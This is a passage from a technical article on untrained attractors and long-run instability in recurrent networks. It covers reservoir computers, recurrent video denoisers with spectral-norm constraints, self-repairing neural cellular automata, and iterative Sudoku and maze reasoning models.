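The network now has no input, so it has ordinary attractors. Training has succeeded if the readout from one of them has the same long-term behaviour as the original system. For a chaotic system, researchers compare the shape and statistics of the motion, because no copy can match the original motion point for point for long.

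### A perfect fit with a second attractor

The regression uses only the states the network visited while following the training signal. The readout also produces an output for every other state, but no data constrain that output.

Even a single neuron can have this problem. Suppose it follows $\dot r = -r + \tanh(2u)$ and the training signal is constant at $u = 1$. The neuron settles at $r = 0.964$, and a readout of $1.037\,r$ reproduces the signal exactly. In closed loop, 0.964 is a stable fixed point, as intended, but so is −0.964, where the output is −1.

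The squared activities in $q(r)$ are meant to break this symmetry. When they are included and the penalty is very small, ridge regression gives the readout $0.538\,r + 0.518\,r^2$, which again fits perfectly. The mirror image disappears, but a new stable fixed point appears at about −0.07, and every negative starting value leads to it. Checking the fit on the training data would not reveal either of these extra attractors.

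The same thing can happen in a large network. When a signal with three variables drives 1,000 neurons, the network's state usually stays close to a surface with far fewer than 1,000 dimensions. *Learning Beyond Experience* points out that the readout may misrepresent the original system when the state is far from that surface.

### A fixed point between two chaotic attractors

Flynn, Tsachouridis and Amann (2020), in *Multifunctionality in a Reservoir Computer*, trained a network of 1,000 neurons to reproduce either of two chaotic attractors, depending on its starting state. Before the regression, they multiplied the data from one attractor by $\alpha$ and the data from the other by $1-\alpha$. With a spectral radius of 0.7, the network reproduced both for $\alpha$ between about 0.22 and 0.88.

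They then started the network from 1,000 random states. At $\alpha = 0.5$, some runs ended at a stable fixed point between the two chaotic attractors, although the training data contained no such point. At $\alpha = 0.45$ and $0.55$, the network had a second untrained fixed point, closer to whichever attractor had more weight in training.

Flynn and colleagues followed these points by changing $\alpha$ in small steps, retraining the network each time and starting it from the previous fixed point. The readout weights changed smoothly with $\alpha$, but the fixed points appeared and vanished abruptly, with hysteresis, which suggests fold bifurcations. At a spectral radius of 0.77, three untrained fixed points coexisted for $\alpha$ between 0.487 and 0.517. At 0.107, where the network could no longer hold both targets, an untrained fixed point turned into a cycle and then, through period doublings,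 into a chaotic attractor.

When the network failed to reproduce one of its targets, its state often ended on one of these same fixed points. The untrained attractors therefore affect how the network fails, even if they go unnoticed while it works. Physical systems can have untrained attractors too. *Confabulation dynamics in a reservoir computer* (O'Hagan, Keane and Flynn, 2025) describes a soft robot that another team trained to crawl and to shake, and that had five other stable motions it was not trained to produce.

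### Fifty networks and one Lorenz attractor

Flynn and colleagues concluded that some untrained attractor would be present whatever the target. The 2025 experiments give less support to this claim. O'Hagan and colleagues trained networks of 100 neurons on the Lorenz attractor, using 50 random connection matrices. They rescaled each matrix to a range of spectral radii and started every trained network from 100 random states.

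| Spectral radius | Most common results |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only untrained attractors, in all 50 networks |
| 0.05 | A poor copy of the Lorenz attractor alongside untrained attractors |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | A good copy and no untrained attractor found |
| 0.7 to 1.1 | Good and poor copies about equally often, with a growing number of complete failures |
| Above 1.1 | A poor copy |

At a spectral radius of zero, the neurons affect each other only through the readout, and no network reproduced the target. No single value worked for every network. Some matrices gave good copies at low values, while one needed a spectral radius above 0.9. The networks with no known untrained attractors may also have had some, with basins so small that the 100 starting points missed them.

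O'Hagan and colleagues grouped the untrained attractors by the region they occupied but did not count them by type. At a spectral radius of 0.15, one region was the most common, and a few networks had three untrained attractors at once. The counts depend partly on how the team classified outputs. Their algorithm initially labelled any output that became constant or periodic as untrained, but it labelled a chaotic output that stayed in the right region as a poor copy, so the counts could miss some chaotic untrained attractors.

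The length of a test also matters, because an unstable copy of the Lorenz attractor can look correct for a while. In the most common route to a working network, the output at smaller spectral radii resembled the Lorenz attractor only briefly before the state moved to an untrained attractor. As the spectral radius increased, the resemblance lasted longer, until the copy became stable. O'Hagan and colleagues had to extend their runs of one network to 30,000 time units to tell whether the copy was stable, while their standard prediction lasted only 100.

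### Between two trained settings

A reservoir computer can also store two attractors at different values of a constant bias $b$ inside every neuron's tanh function. O'Hagan and colleagues trained one attractor at $+b$ and the other at $-b$, with a single readout for both, and then varied the bias between and beyond these values.

In one task, the two attractors were a period-4 cycle, which repeats after four loops, and a period-1 cycle, which repeats after one. Both came from the same system. Changing a parameter of that system turns the period-1 cycle into a period-2 cycle and then a period-4 cycle, so a network that generalized correctly would have a period-2 cycle about halfway between the trained settings. In the other task, the attractors came from two unrelated chaotic systems, the Lorenz and Halvorsen equations.

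| Trained biases | Between the two cycles | Between Lorenz and Halvorsen |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.4 | A continuous change, but with the period doublings in the wrong places | A gap from about −0.01 to 0.09, filled by an untrained fixed point |
| ±0.3 | A continuous change with extra stretches of chaos | Both families of attractors coexist from 0.20 to 0.21 |
| ±0.2 | A gap from −0.04 to −0.024, filled by an untrained fixed point | Both families coexist from −0.04 to −0.038 |
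| ±0.1 | Both trained cycles already come out wrong, with period 2 | A continuous change through a fixed point, but with poor copies of the targets |

O'Hagan and colleagues call an attractor "generated" if it develops from a trained one as the bias changes, and "untrained" only if it does not. Of the seven untrained attractors in the task with the cycles, three were fixed points over most or all of their range, two were cycles and two were at least partly chaotic.

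Extra training data did not remove the gaps. With the biases at ±0.2, O'Hagan and colleagues added the missing period-2 cycle at zero. The network reproduced all three cycles, but none of the attractors that developed from them remained stable between 0.06 and 0.12. A gap also remained when they used training data at five bias values, though the network followed the original system slightly better. They had to change the spectral radius and input strength each time, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the data.

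Some of the attractors that the networks added without training were correct. The network trained at biases of ±0.4 went through further period doublings to chaos as the bias rose above 0.4, as the original system does when its parameter moves past the period-4 cycle. At about 0.415 the chaotic attractor lost its stability, and an untrained period-1 cycle replaced it. This cycle was consistent with a mirror-image cycle that exists in the original system but was missing from the training data.

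### Why the state has to settle somewhere

O'Hagan and colleagues attribute untrained attractors to the network's bounded state. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, any activity above 1 falls and any activity below −1 rises, so the state cannot grow without limit. If the copy of the target is unstable, the state must end up somewhere else. In a related design without such a bound, the output can grow towards infinity.

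The same argument helps explain why some networks switch between two failed copies. Flynn and Amann (2024), in *Exploring the origins of switching dynamics in a multifunctional reservoir computer*, trained a network to trace two circles of radius 5 in opposite directions. With the centres 13 units apart, the network could trace both at a spectral radius of 0.7. As they lowered this value, one circle became unstable at 0.277, and runs that started on it wandered for a long time before moving to the second circle. At 0.217 the second circle was also unstable. The state then moved back and forth between the remains of both circles on a new chaotic attractor, although the network received no input. At 0.135 the switching stopped, and the state moved to a fixed point that had already been stable while the switching occurred.

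When the circles were moved close enough to touch, the switching began at a much higher spectral radius, as a figure-eight cycle. It disappeared when the centres were 7 units apart and came back when they were 4 units apart.

Boundedness explains where the state can go after a failure, but not why untrained attractors coexist with good copies, as in the 2020 network. The single neuron above suggests that they coexist because the training data do not constrain the readout everywhere. Extra attractors can also occur without boundedness, as in the cubic equation from the first section, which has two attractors although its state can take any value. A bounded network may have no extra attractors, because it can contract to the trained attractor alone.

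O'Hagan and colleagues describe both untrained attractors and a chatbot's false statements as *confabulation*, a psychology term for false but plausible information that fills a gap in memory. They conjecture that every bounded learning system can confabulate.

The experiments show that a network can produce a definite output where its training gave no guidance, and a chatbot can do that too. But O'Hagan and colleagues did not test any language models. Boundedness also limits only the range of the outputs and does not make them false, since "I don't know" and an invented reference are both bounded outputs.

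A constant output is also not a plausible imitation of the Lorenz attractor, so the poor copies are arguably closer to confabulation than the untrained attractors are. Between the Lorenz and Halvorsen settings, there is no correct output, so the network's output can't be wrong. To support the comparison between untrained attractors and confabulation, researchers would need evidence that a chatbot's false statements come from states that the model returns to after small disturbances.

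### Networks that inferred a missing attractor

In *Model-free inference of unseen attractors*, Röhm, Gauthier and Fischer (2021) used a four-variable system with three attractors. Two are mirror-image cycles, and the third is a torus, on which the motion combines two rhythms and never repeats exactly. They trained a 300-neuron network on a single run that approached one of the cycles. With suitable settings, the closed-loop network also reproduced the other cycle and the torus. The method succeeded only partly on a harder version with two chaotic attractors and a torus. In some examples, the training run was noisy.

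The training run has to include motion away from the attractor. In this system the cycle attracts so strongly that discarding a long warm-up period would leave only a single closed loop of data, which contains little information about the surrounding state space.

Röhm and colleagues had two advantages a developer might not have. They chose the network's settings using errors on all the attractors, including those missing from the training data. To reach an unseen attractor, they also gave the network the beginning of a real run that led there. They acknowledge that a failure is hard to detect without data from the unseen attractor.

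Reservoir computers can also extrapolate through a bifurcation. Röhm and colleagues describe work by Kim and colleagues, who gave a network the system's parameter as an extra input and trained it only on data from parameter values below a bifurcation. The network correctly predicted the bifurcation.

### What separates the two outcomes

*Learning Beyond Experience* varied the coverage of the training data directly, using the equation

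$$\ddot x = -\tfrac12\dot x + x - \tfrac{1}{10}x^3.$$

Norton, Zhang and Girvan trained a 75-neuron network on ten runs of a system in which an object can come to rest at $x = 3.16$ or $x = -3.16$. All ten runs ended at −3.16. When the starting positions and speeds ranged from −10 to 10, the network correctly predicted the other resting point and most of its basin. When they ranged from −4 to 4, it missed that point, and some of the network's own runs settled at a false one near 1.11.

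The equation suggests why the range matters. An object released from rest at 10 passes both resting points before friction traps it, so even a run that ends on the left can include data from the right. An object released from rest within 4 units of the centre lacks the energy to cross to the other side. The successful network therefore had no data from the other basin, but it did have data from nearby states.

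When the range was at least about −7 to 7, training on one basin worked as well as training on both. Adding more runs from a narrow range did not solve the problem, while a few from a wide range were often enough.

A harder test used a pendulum above three magnets, where the basins are finely interwoven. After training on 100 runs that ended at one magnet, a 2,500-neuron network predicted the correct magnet in 67% of cases, against 47% for choosing the magnet nearest to the pendulum at the start of the prediction. Only 9 of 90,000 predictions ended on a false attractor by the team's criterion, but that criterion allowed for small errors, such as a small cycle the network produced at one unseen magnet where the real pendulum comes to rest.

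Norton and colleagues suggest that ridge regression may help because it favours small weights and therefore simple solutions, but they did not test this. In the single-neuron example, the same preference created a false attractor, so it can't be enough by itself. Göring and colleagues' theorem still applies, so success on a few systems does not mean reservoir computers can infer unvisited basins in general.

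Better coverage in the training data does not always correct the structure around an attractor. *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing* (Zaman, Khan and de Jong, November 2026) studied a chaotic system with no fixed points. Its attractor is *hidden*, meaning that its basin does not include states arbitrarily close to any fixed point, so a search that starts near fixed points cannot find it. The paper's reservoirs, made of coupled oscillators, could reproduce the chaotic motion accurately and still have fixed points that the original system lacked. In the one example where the training data also included runs from outside the attractor, the extra fixed point moved but did not disappear. It was unstable, so it was not an untrained attractor.

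A tanh network could not avoid this error, because its closed-loop state stays inside a cube, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous flow that never leaves a cube has at least one fixed point. The theorem does not apply to an oscillator network, because its state consists of angles. Zaman and colleagues changed the equation of one oscillator in a ring so that no readout could produce a fixed point. Of 420 combinations of settings, 47 then gave a hidden attractor with accurate long-term statistics, compared with 14 for the ordinary ring. Part of this improvement is automatic, because a network without fixed points cannot fail the test for hiddenness.

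A drawback of the change is that the modified network lacks the echo state property for every constant input. If it forgot its starting state, any run would converge with a delayed copy of itself, which would require a fixed point, and the network has none under constant input. It can still contract locally when the input varies.

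## Networks run for longer than they were trained: a video denoiser and a self-repairing image

A network that processes video can look correct for a while before it fails, just as an unstable copy of the Lorenz attractor can. Recurrent video networks usually train on clips of up to about ten frames, because longer clips need too much memory, but in use they may run for hours.

### A denoiser that collapses

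A recurrent video denoiser carries information forward from earlier frames, which improves the picture because the noise differs from frame to frame while the scene mostly stays the same. In *Diagnosing and Preventing Instabilities in Recurrent Video Processing*, Tanay, Sootla and colleagues (2020) retrained a published denoiser on seven-frame clips and ran it on four videos, each 1,600 frames long (about a minute).

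On all four, the picture quality collapsed at some point between frames 200 and 1,500 and never recovered. Coloured blotches appeared at random places and grew until they covered the frame. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), the usual measure of picture quality, fell from around 35 decibels to below 0, which means the typical error was larger than the whole range from black to white.

Tanay and colleagues attribute the collapse to positive feedback. Features computed from one frame enter the computation for the next, so a pattern that the loop amplifies keeps growing. A pattern that grows 5% per frame is 1.6 times as strong after ten frames but about 300 million times as strong after 400, so training on short clips does little to discourage this growth. In a simple check of six designs with random weights and random input, only the three with feedback diverged.

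Limiting the output to a fixed range hides the divergence without stopping its cause. If the limit applies only to the displayed picture, the hidden state keeps growing. If the limit is inside the loop, the state grows until it reaches the limit and gets stuck there. For example, a value that starts at 0.01 and grows by 5% per step, but cannot exceed 1, reaches 1 after 95 steps and stays there. The output is now bounded, but the network has settled on an attractor it wasn't trained to reach.

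The video itself affects whether the loop amplifies anything. In *Stable Long-Term Recurrent Video Super-Resolution*, Chiche, Woiselle and colleagues (2021) found that networks that sharpen low-resolution video diverged when the scene barely moved. In one video, artifacts covered a motionless branch but not the bird that kept moving on it. The researchers explain that training on short clips rewards a network for adding detail quickly. Motion makes the network discard old detail, while in a still scene the detail keeps accumulating. These networks are therefore more likely to diverge on security footage of an empty corridor than on footage of a busy street.

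### Searching for a clip that breaks the network

Tanay and colleagues search for a clip that triggers the failure, because running a network on ordinary video is an unreliable test when nobody knows which video to use or for how long. They start with 81 frames of random pixels, each 64 by 64, and keep the network's weights fixed. They then adjust the input pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient-based optimisation to make the central pixel of the middle output frame as extreme as possible.

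In a stable network, only the last few frames before the middle one affect that pixel, and the output soon returns to normal. In an unstable network, even the earliest frames affect the pixel, and the output is still diverging at the end of the clip.

This search and a test on two and a half hours of ordinary video, about 200,000 frames, identified the same three of six trained denoisers as unstable. The search exposed one of the three with an 81-frame clip, although that denoiser had survived two of the four 1,600-frame videos. A tenth of its collapses took more than 5,709 frames, or about four minutes of video.

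The search can miss a destabilising clip, so a negative result does not prove that the network is stable. If the search does find one, the network may still not fail in use, because the clip could be one that no camera would record. The agreement on all six denoisers suggests that neither problem is common, but six is a small sample.

### Making the loop contract

Contraction rules out this kind of divergence. Suppose the feedback loop is a chain of layers with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_l$, separated by ReLUs. A ReLU never increases the distance between two states, so one pass through the loop stretches that distance by a factor of at most

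$$L \le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_l\|,$$

where $\|W_i\|$ is the layer's largest singular value, also called its *spectral norm*. If every norm is below 1, so is the product, and the loop contracts, so a bounded input cannot make it diverge.

A norm of exactly 1 does not guarantee stability. For example, the rule $x \mapsto x + 1$ preserves all distances, but repeating it makes the value grow forever. The networks that the two video papers trained with norms of 1 were stable in tests, but the proof does not strictly cover them. It also does not cover a loop with a residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output and can push the factor above 1.

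The bound is of little use for networks trained without the constraint. Their layers had norms of around 6, whether or not the network was stable, and ten such layers give a bound of about 60 million. Developers therefore have to impose the constraint during training. An earlier method normalised a rearranged version of each layer's weights and left the true norms at about 2.5. Tanay and colleagues estimate the true norm by applying the layer and its transpose to a random image. This makes training take about 2.2 times as long but does not slow the finished network.

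The product of the layers' norms often greatly overestimates the real stretching, because successive layers may stretch different directions. For example, if one layer multiplies two values by 2 and 0.1 and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 2, the product of the norms is 4, but together the layers shrink both values to a fifth. A relaxed constraint therefore allows norms of 2 but limits each layer's *stable rank*, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. A layer with a low stable rank stretches only a few directions strongly, so the next layer is less likely to stretch the same ones.

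Tanay and colleagues tested both constraints on their least stable denoiser, which usually collapsed within 75 frames. They also tried simply scaling down the feedback:

| Version | PSNR on the seventh frame | Approximate increase in squared error | Stable in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 35.74 | – | No |
| Norms of 1 | 35.31 | 10% | Yes |
| Norms of 2, low stable rank | 35.59 | 4% | Yes |
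| Feedback multiplied by 0.55 | 34.62 | 29% | Yes |

The constraints also shorten the network's memory. If each step shrinks differences to 90% of their previous size, an old frame's influence falls below 1% after 44 frames. At 50%, it does so after seven frames. The relaxed constraint shortened the memory less, but it carries no guarantee.

### Constraining only the part that needs it

The relaxed constraint failed when Chiche and colleagues applied it to super-resolution with the same settings. The strict constraint prevented divergence but blurred the picture. Unlike denoising, sharpening an image requires amplifying fine detail, which a network cannot do if none of its layers may amplify anything.

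Their solution was to separate the two jobs. One group of layers processes the incoming frames and another produces the output, both without constraints. Only a small recurrent part in the middle has to meet the norm constraint. On three still scenes of 379 frames and one of 172, the average PSNR was:

| Network | First 50 frames | Last 50 frames |
|---|---|---|
| No recurrence | 32.20 | 32.07 |
| Recurrent, no constraint | 33.08 | 30.57 |
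| Recurrent, relaxed constraint | 32.45 | 29.98 |
| Recurrent, strict constraint everywhere | 30.98 | 30.95 |
| Recurrent, strict constraint in the middle only | 32.80 | 32.62 |

The last network also remained stable for 8,782 frames. Its memory reached back about 28 frames, and it scored 0.56 decibels below the similar unconstrained network on a standard set of short clips. The unconstrained network, which later diverges, would therefore have looked better in a test on short clips alone.

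Some newer architectures contract whatever their trained weights are. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, propose the Decoupled-Gate Network, whose layers follow

$$h_{k+1} = f_k \circ \tanh(h_k) + i_k \circ \tilde h_k,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The gates $f_k$ and $i_k$ and the new content $\tilde h_k$ depend only on the layer's input. Two copies of a layer with the same input therefore have the same gates and the same content, and the last term cancels when one state is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference shrinks by at least the largest entry of $f_k$, which stays below a limit less than 1 for bounded inputs. In a stack of layers, the first layer's copies converge, then the second's, and so on.

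The guarantee does not cover how fast this happens. If a gate stays at 0.999, a difference may take about 700 steps to halve. De Carli and colleagues tested the design on simulations of a chemical reactor and a system of water tanks, with seven neurons per layer. Its accuracy scores were 95.6% on the reactor and 92.6% on the tanks, compared with 96.1% and 94.0% for a version whose gates also depend on the state. They did not test it on video, where the loss of accuracy could be larger.

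### Training a picture to stay

Tanay and colleagues tried longer training clips as a remedy, using a denoiser small enough to train on 56 frames at a time. It was still unstable in use, and its gradients sometimes exploded during training. Another way to expose a network to long runs is to start each short training run where an earlier one ended.

Developers of *neural cellular automata* use this method. Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced these networks in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020). The image is a grid of cells, one per pixel, and each cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour, one shows whether it is alive, and the other twelve are hidden. At every step, the same small neural network updates each cell from its own state and those of its neighbours:

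$$S(x,y) \leftarrow S(x,y) + f(N(x,y)),$$

where $S(x,y)$ is the cell's state and $N(x,y)$ is its neighbourhood. The grid starts with one living cell, and after 64 or more steps it should show a target picture, such as a gecko.

If training checks the picture only at that point, the network isn't trained to keep it afterwards. Stovold (2023), in *Neural Cellular Automata Can Respond to Signals*, trained one network this way to grow six different figures within 200 steps. When it ran for longer, figures tended to fall apart, sprout parts of other figures or turn into them. One blue heart sprouted a green heart and then became red.

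*Pool training* is meant to make the picture an attractor. Finished grids go into a pool, and later training runs start either from grids drawn at random from the pool or from new single cells. Each run is short, but a grid can pass through many of them, so the network has to preserve the picture when it starts from states it produced itself. Developers also erase parts of some grids before a run, which trains the network to repair them and should widen the attractor's basin. Some repair may appear without this training, since Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Mordvintsev's butterflies regrew lost wings although he had not designed them to.

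Pool training does not guarantee stability. In *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (2020), the cells of a handwritten digit exchange information until they agree on which digit they form. In the first version, all cells agreed for 78% of digits at step 80 but 66% at step 200. The hidden values kept growing, as in the video networks, probably because the training loss always rewarded larger outputs. Using a loss with fixed target values and adding some noise during training raised agreement at step 200 to 88%.

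### Three geckos that never come to rest

Training constrains only the visible numbers, so a picture that stays the same for thousands of steps suggests a fixed point but doesn't prove one. In *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, Kvalsund and Stovold (2026) tested three gecko networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They updated every cell at every step, whereas the original design updates a random half.

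In one detailed run, the gecko looked finished by step 60, but the full state took about 1,000 steps to settle into its long-term motion. None of the networks reached a fixed point, but the motion was too small to see. In the first network, the state of 25,600 numbers moved around a loop about 0.016 across.

To classify the motion, Kvalsund and Stovold estimated the *Lyapunov spectrum*, which lists the growth rates of small displacements in several independent directions, from largest to smallest. They followed ten displacements (50 for the third network) over 10,000 steps and made them perpendicular again at every step, as in the calculation of the conditional exponent. They measured the growth by running displaced copies of the network. This method needs no Jacobian, but the result can depend on the size of the displacements.

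The method is not very precise. For the Lorenz equations, whose exponents are known to be 0.906, 0 and −14.573, it gave 1.005, 0.003 and −14.953.

They also computed *Fourier spectra*, which show how strongly the state oscillates at each frequency. A simple cycle has peaks at one frequency and its multiples. *Quasi-periodic* motion, such as motion on a torus, combines several unrelated frequencies. Chaotic motion spreads over a broad range of frequencies.

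| Network | Two largest exponents | Independent frequencies | Kvalsund and Stovold's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 and −0.002 | 1 | Periodic |
| 2 | −0.005 and −0.005 | 4 | Probably quasi-periodic |
| 3 | −0.009 and −0.014 | 3 | Probably quasi-periodic |

There is no sign of chaos, but the negative exponents of the second and third networks are puzzling. In continuous time, a cycle has one exponent of zero because a displacement along it neither grows nor shrinks. Quasi-periodic motion has several exponents of zero. Exponents that are all negative normally indicate a fixed point.

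A fixed point is very unlikely here. At a rate of −0.005, the motion would shrink by a factor of about 22,000 every 2,000 steps, but it did not shrink noticeably in runs of 60,000 steps. Kvalsund and Stovold conclude that the true exponents are probably zero and that numerical error hid this.

Because these networks update in discrete steps, the exponents of a stable cycle through a finite number of states can all be negative. For example, the single neuron that alternates between 0.96 and −0.96 has an exponent of about −1.8. The second and third networks could therefore also be on very long exact cycles. These are hard to distinguish from quasi-periodic motion in a finite recording, but the networks' states keep changing in both cases.

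### The same picture in a different state

Kvalsund and Stovold then disturbed the networks. After small random changes, the first and third networks returned to their original motion. When the researchers erased part of the gecko, the picture always recovered, but the network's state sometimes ended up in a second mode. In the first network, this second mode was another loop. Its centre was 0.6 from the original loop's centre, which is more than 35 times the original loop's width. Runs that recovered fully ended within 0.001 of the original centre.

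In the third network, the second mode also had a different shape, and the runs that reached it ended very close together. This suggests a second attractor. But these runs lasted only 1,500 steps, while Kvalsund and Stovold gave the undisturbed networks 2,000 to 4,000 steps to settle. The second mode could therefore still be a slow stage on the way back.

Two states that show the same picture can respond differently to the same input. Stovold trained a figure to change colour whenever one cell received a signal for a single step. In early attempts, the figure changed from green to red and back to green, as intended, but then did not respond to any further signal. The weights had not changed, so the second green figure must have had a different hidden state from the first. Stovold concluded that the signal had replaced the figure with another that looked the same, rather than recolouring it.

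Sending repeated signals to the same figure during training solved the problem, and the new version responded to as many as 28 signals in an informal test. In *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*, Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026) later checked whether a gecko trained this way returned to the same green state. They used *persistent homology*, which connects recorded states at increasing distances and identifies loops that persist over a wide range of distances. They found no large loop after 1,000 or 2,000 rounds of training, but after 4,000 they found one that ran from green to blue and back. This is good evidence that the gecko returned to the same state, although a green state slightly different from the first would produce much the same loop.

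The same gecko could still recover into the wrong state. When Stovold and colleagues erased its middle while it was blue, it repaired its shape but turned green and stayed green. It had been trained with signals instead of damage, so it had not learned which colour to restore. In another of Stovold's networks, which could grow geckos with any combination of legs, a damaged gecko often regrew with a different combination.

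Unlike damage, which is brief, a lasting disturbance can change which pictures are stable. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (2021) describes a network that grows a picture of a lizard, in which every living cell's state is multiplied by a specially trained matrix at each step. The lizard loses its tail and remains stable without it. When the multiplication stops, the tail grows back. Reversing the disturbance gives the lizard a longer tail, but if the reversed disturbance is too strong, the pattern grows without limit.

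### Why the video remedy does not suit the gecko

Cellular automata can therefore diverge too, but the gecko networks failed differently. Their activity stayed bounded and the picture looked right, but their hidden state ended up different.

Contraction suits a denoiser because each video has one correct output, whatever the network processed before. It could not work for the self-repairing automaton, which needs at least two attractors under the same rule. An empty grid stays empty, because new cells come to life only next to living ones, and a finished gecko has to persist as well. A gecko that changes colour needs one attractor for each colour.

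The tests for divergence would also miss the second mode. The search for a destabilising clip targets extreme outputs, and the second mode has ordinary ones. A longer run from the usual single cell would follow the same path each time. To find the second mode, a tester has to damage the figure and compare the hidden numbers before and after. A difference in those numbers matters little if only the picture counts, but Stovold's early figure had lost a function. It responded correctly to the first two signals but not to the third.

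## Reasoning models that iterate to an answer, including wrong ones

The self-repairing gecko grows without outside input, so its attractors depend only on the trained rule. A reasoning model needs different attractors for different questions. One family of models gets them by applying the same block of layers repeatedly to an internal state $z$, while the question $x$ stays fixed as a constant input:

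$$z \leftarrow f(z;\,x).$$

The question determines the attractors, and the model reads its answer from the state where the updates end, ideally a stable fixed point.

An old method for calculating square roots works the same way, repeatedly applying the rule $z \leftarrow \tfrac12(z + x/z)$. With $x = 9$ and a starting value of 1, the state moves to 5, 3.4, 3.02 and then 3.0001. With $x = 16$, it would settle at 4 instead. But with $x = 9$, every negative starting value leads to −3, which is just as stable as 3 but wrong if the task asks for the positive root. The state stops moving once it reaches −3, so its motion doesn't reveal the mistake.

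### Solving for the point where the loop settles

This approach goes back to *deep equilibrium models*, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019. These models use a root-finding algorithm to compute their internal representation as a fixed point, $z^* = f(z^*;x)$, instead of passing the input through a set number of layers.

Training requires knowing how the fixed point moves when the weights $\theta$ change. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives

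$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta},$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$ with respect to the state. The formula uses only the fixed point itself, so training doesn't need to store the steps that led there, and memory use stays the same however many steps the solver takes.

Many later models save more computation by leaving out the factor $(I-J)^{-1}$, which gives the *one-step gradient*. This can be far too small. For the rule $z \leftarrow 0.9z + x$, the fixed point is $10x$, so the true gradient with respect to $x$ is 10, but the one-step gradient is 1. Both formulas assume that the state has reached a fixed point.

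### Spoiling a solved puzzle

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on this assumption. It updates its state up to 16 times per puzzle. Training scores the output after every update but sends the gradient back through only that update. After training on variations of 1,000 puzzles, HRM solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus.

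Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested whether HRM keeps a correct solution after reaching it. It did on the hard puzzles, but when they gave it nearly finished grids, with only one row or one cell missing, it kept the correct solution only about 75% of the time. In some runs the answer was right after the first two updates and then became wrong. In others it was wrong throughout, even with one cell missing. These errors are possible because HRM outputs all 81 cells and can overwrite digits that the puzzle supplied.

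Ren and Liu attribute HRM's failures on easy puzzles to its training only on very hard ones, which gave it little practice with nearly complete grids. They added a simpler copy of each training puzzle, with some of the hidden digits filled in. The failures on easy puzzles disappeared, which supports their explanation, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose to 59.9%. Pool training gives the gecko similar practice by starting some runs from finished pictures.

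### Stuck at a false solution

HRM's average error over many puzzles falls smoothly with each update. On a single hard puzzle, the error usually drops a little, stays flat for many updates and then falls to zero almost at once. The average is smooth because this sudden drop happens at different times for different puzzles.

Ren and Liu sorted the runs into four types. Some found the solution within a few updates, and others stayed near a wrong answer before jumping to the right one. The runs that failed either kept wandering or settled at a fixed point that decodes to a false solution. In an example with one true and one false solution, the state moved towards whichever was closer to its starting point. It reached the true solution in one or two updates if it started nearby, but if it started near the false one, it stayed there for a long time or never left.

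Ren and Liu call both points attractors, but that can't be quite right for runs that escape. HRM's updates contain no randomness, so a state that leaves a region was never in the basin of an attractor there. In those runs the false solution is more likely a saddle or a ghost. Running the model longer would then help, but it wouldn't if the false solution were a true attractor.

To tell true fixed points from false ones, Ren and Liu count rule violations in the decoded grid:

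$$E = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\max\big(0,\ \text{count}(d,u) - 1\big),$$

where $u$ runs over all rows, columns and boxes, and $\text{count}(d,u)$ is how often digit $d$ appears in $u$. One wrong digit in an otherwise correct grid gives $E = 3$, because it repeats a digit in its row, column and box. A legal grid gives zero. In their example, the false solution was a shallow local minimum of $E$, and on a straight path to the true solution, $E$ rose slightly before falling to zero. This doesn't show that HRM minimizes $E$, as Ren and Liu acknowledge. A full check must also compare the grid with the original clues, because HRM can overwrite them.

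### More attempts at the same puzzle

Random changes to the state sometimes moved HRM out of a false solution, but not reliably. Ren and Liu had more success changing the input. Swapping digits throughout a Sudoku, such as all the 3s and 7s, gives an equivalent puzzle, but it is a new input to HRM and can have different attractors. They also ran the same puzzle through ten versions of the network saved during training. With both methods, they took a majority vote among the runs that HRM's stopping rule had ended.

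| Version | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| Simplified training puzzles added | 59.9% | – |
| Vote over ten saved networks | 64.2% | 92.1% |
| Vote over relabelled puzzles | 73.2% | 76.7% |
| Both votes | 85.4% | – |
| All changes combined | 96.9% | 93.3% |

The task in Maze-Hard is to find the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze, and the mazes are relabelled by swapping the start and the end. False attractors were rarer in the mazes, where most failures came from states that did not stay at a solution.

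Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses rather than reasons, partly because repeated attempts help so much. That argument is weak, since a careful solver who sometimes makes mistakes also benefits from starting again. HRM's long stays near false solutions are better evidence that many of its updates make no progress.

### Training correct answers to be attractors

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, try to widen the basins of correct answers during training. They start from a design like HRM's successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, and make two changes. Each training run begins from a random state instead of a fixed one, and each update adds a little noise:

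$$z_{k+1} = z_k + 0.95\,\big(f(z_k;x) - z_k\big) + 0.01\,\varepsilon_k,$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is a list of new Gaussian random numbers. After training, the model can run for more steps or from more starting states. With several starts, it keeps the answer from the run that moves least in its last few steps.

| Version | Steps | Starts | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 | 1 | 84.8% | 44.9% |
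| Random starts in training | 16 | 1 | 86.0% | 68.6% |
| Random starts and noise | 16 | 1 | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| Same model, longer run | 64 | 1 | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| Same model, longer run, more starts | 64 | 128 | 99.8% | 93.0% |

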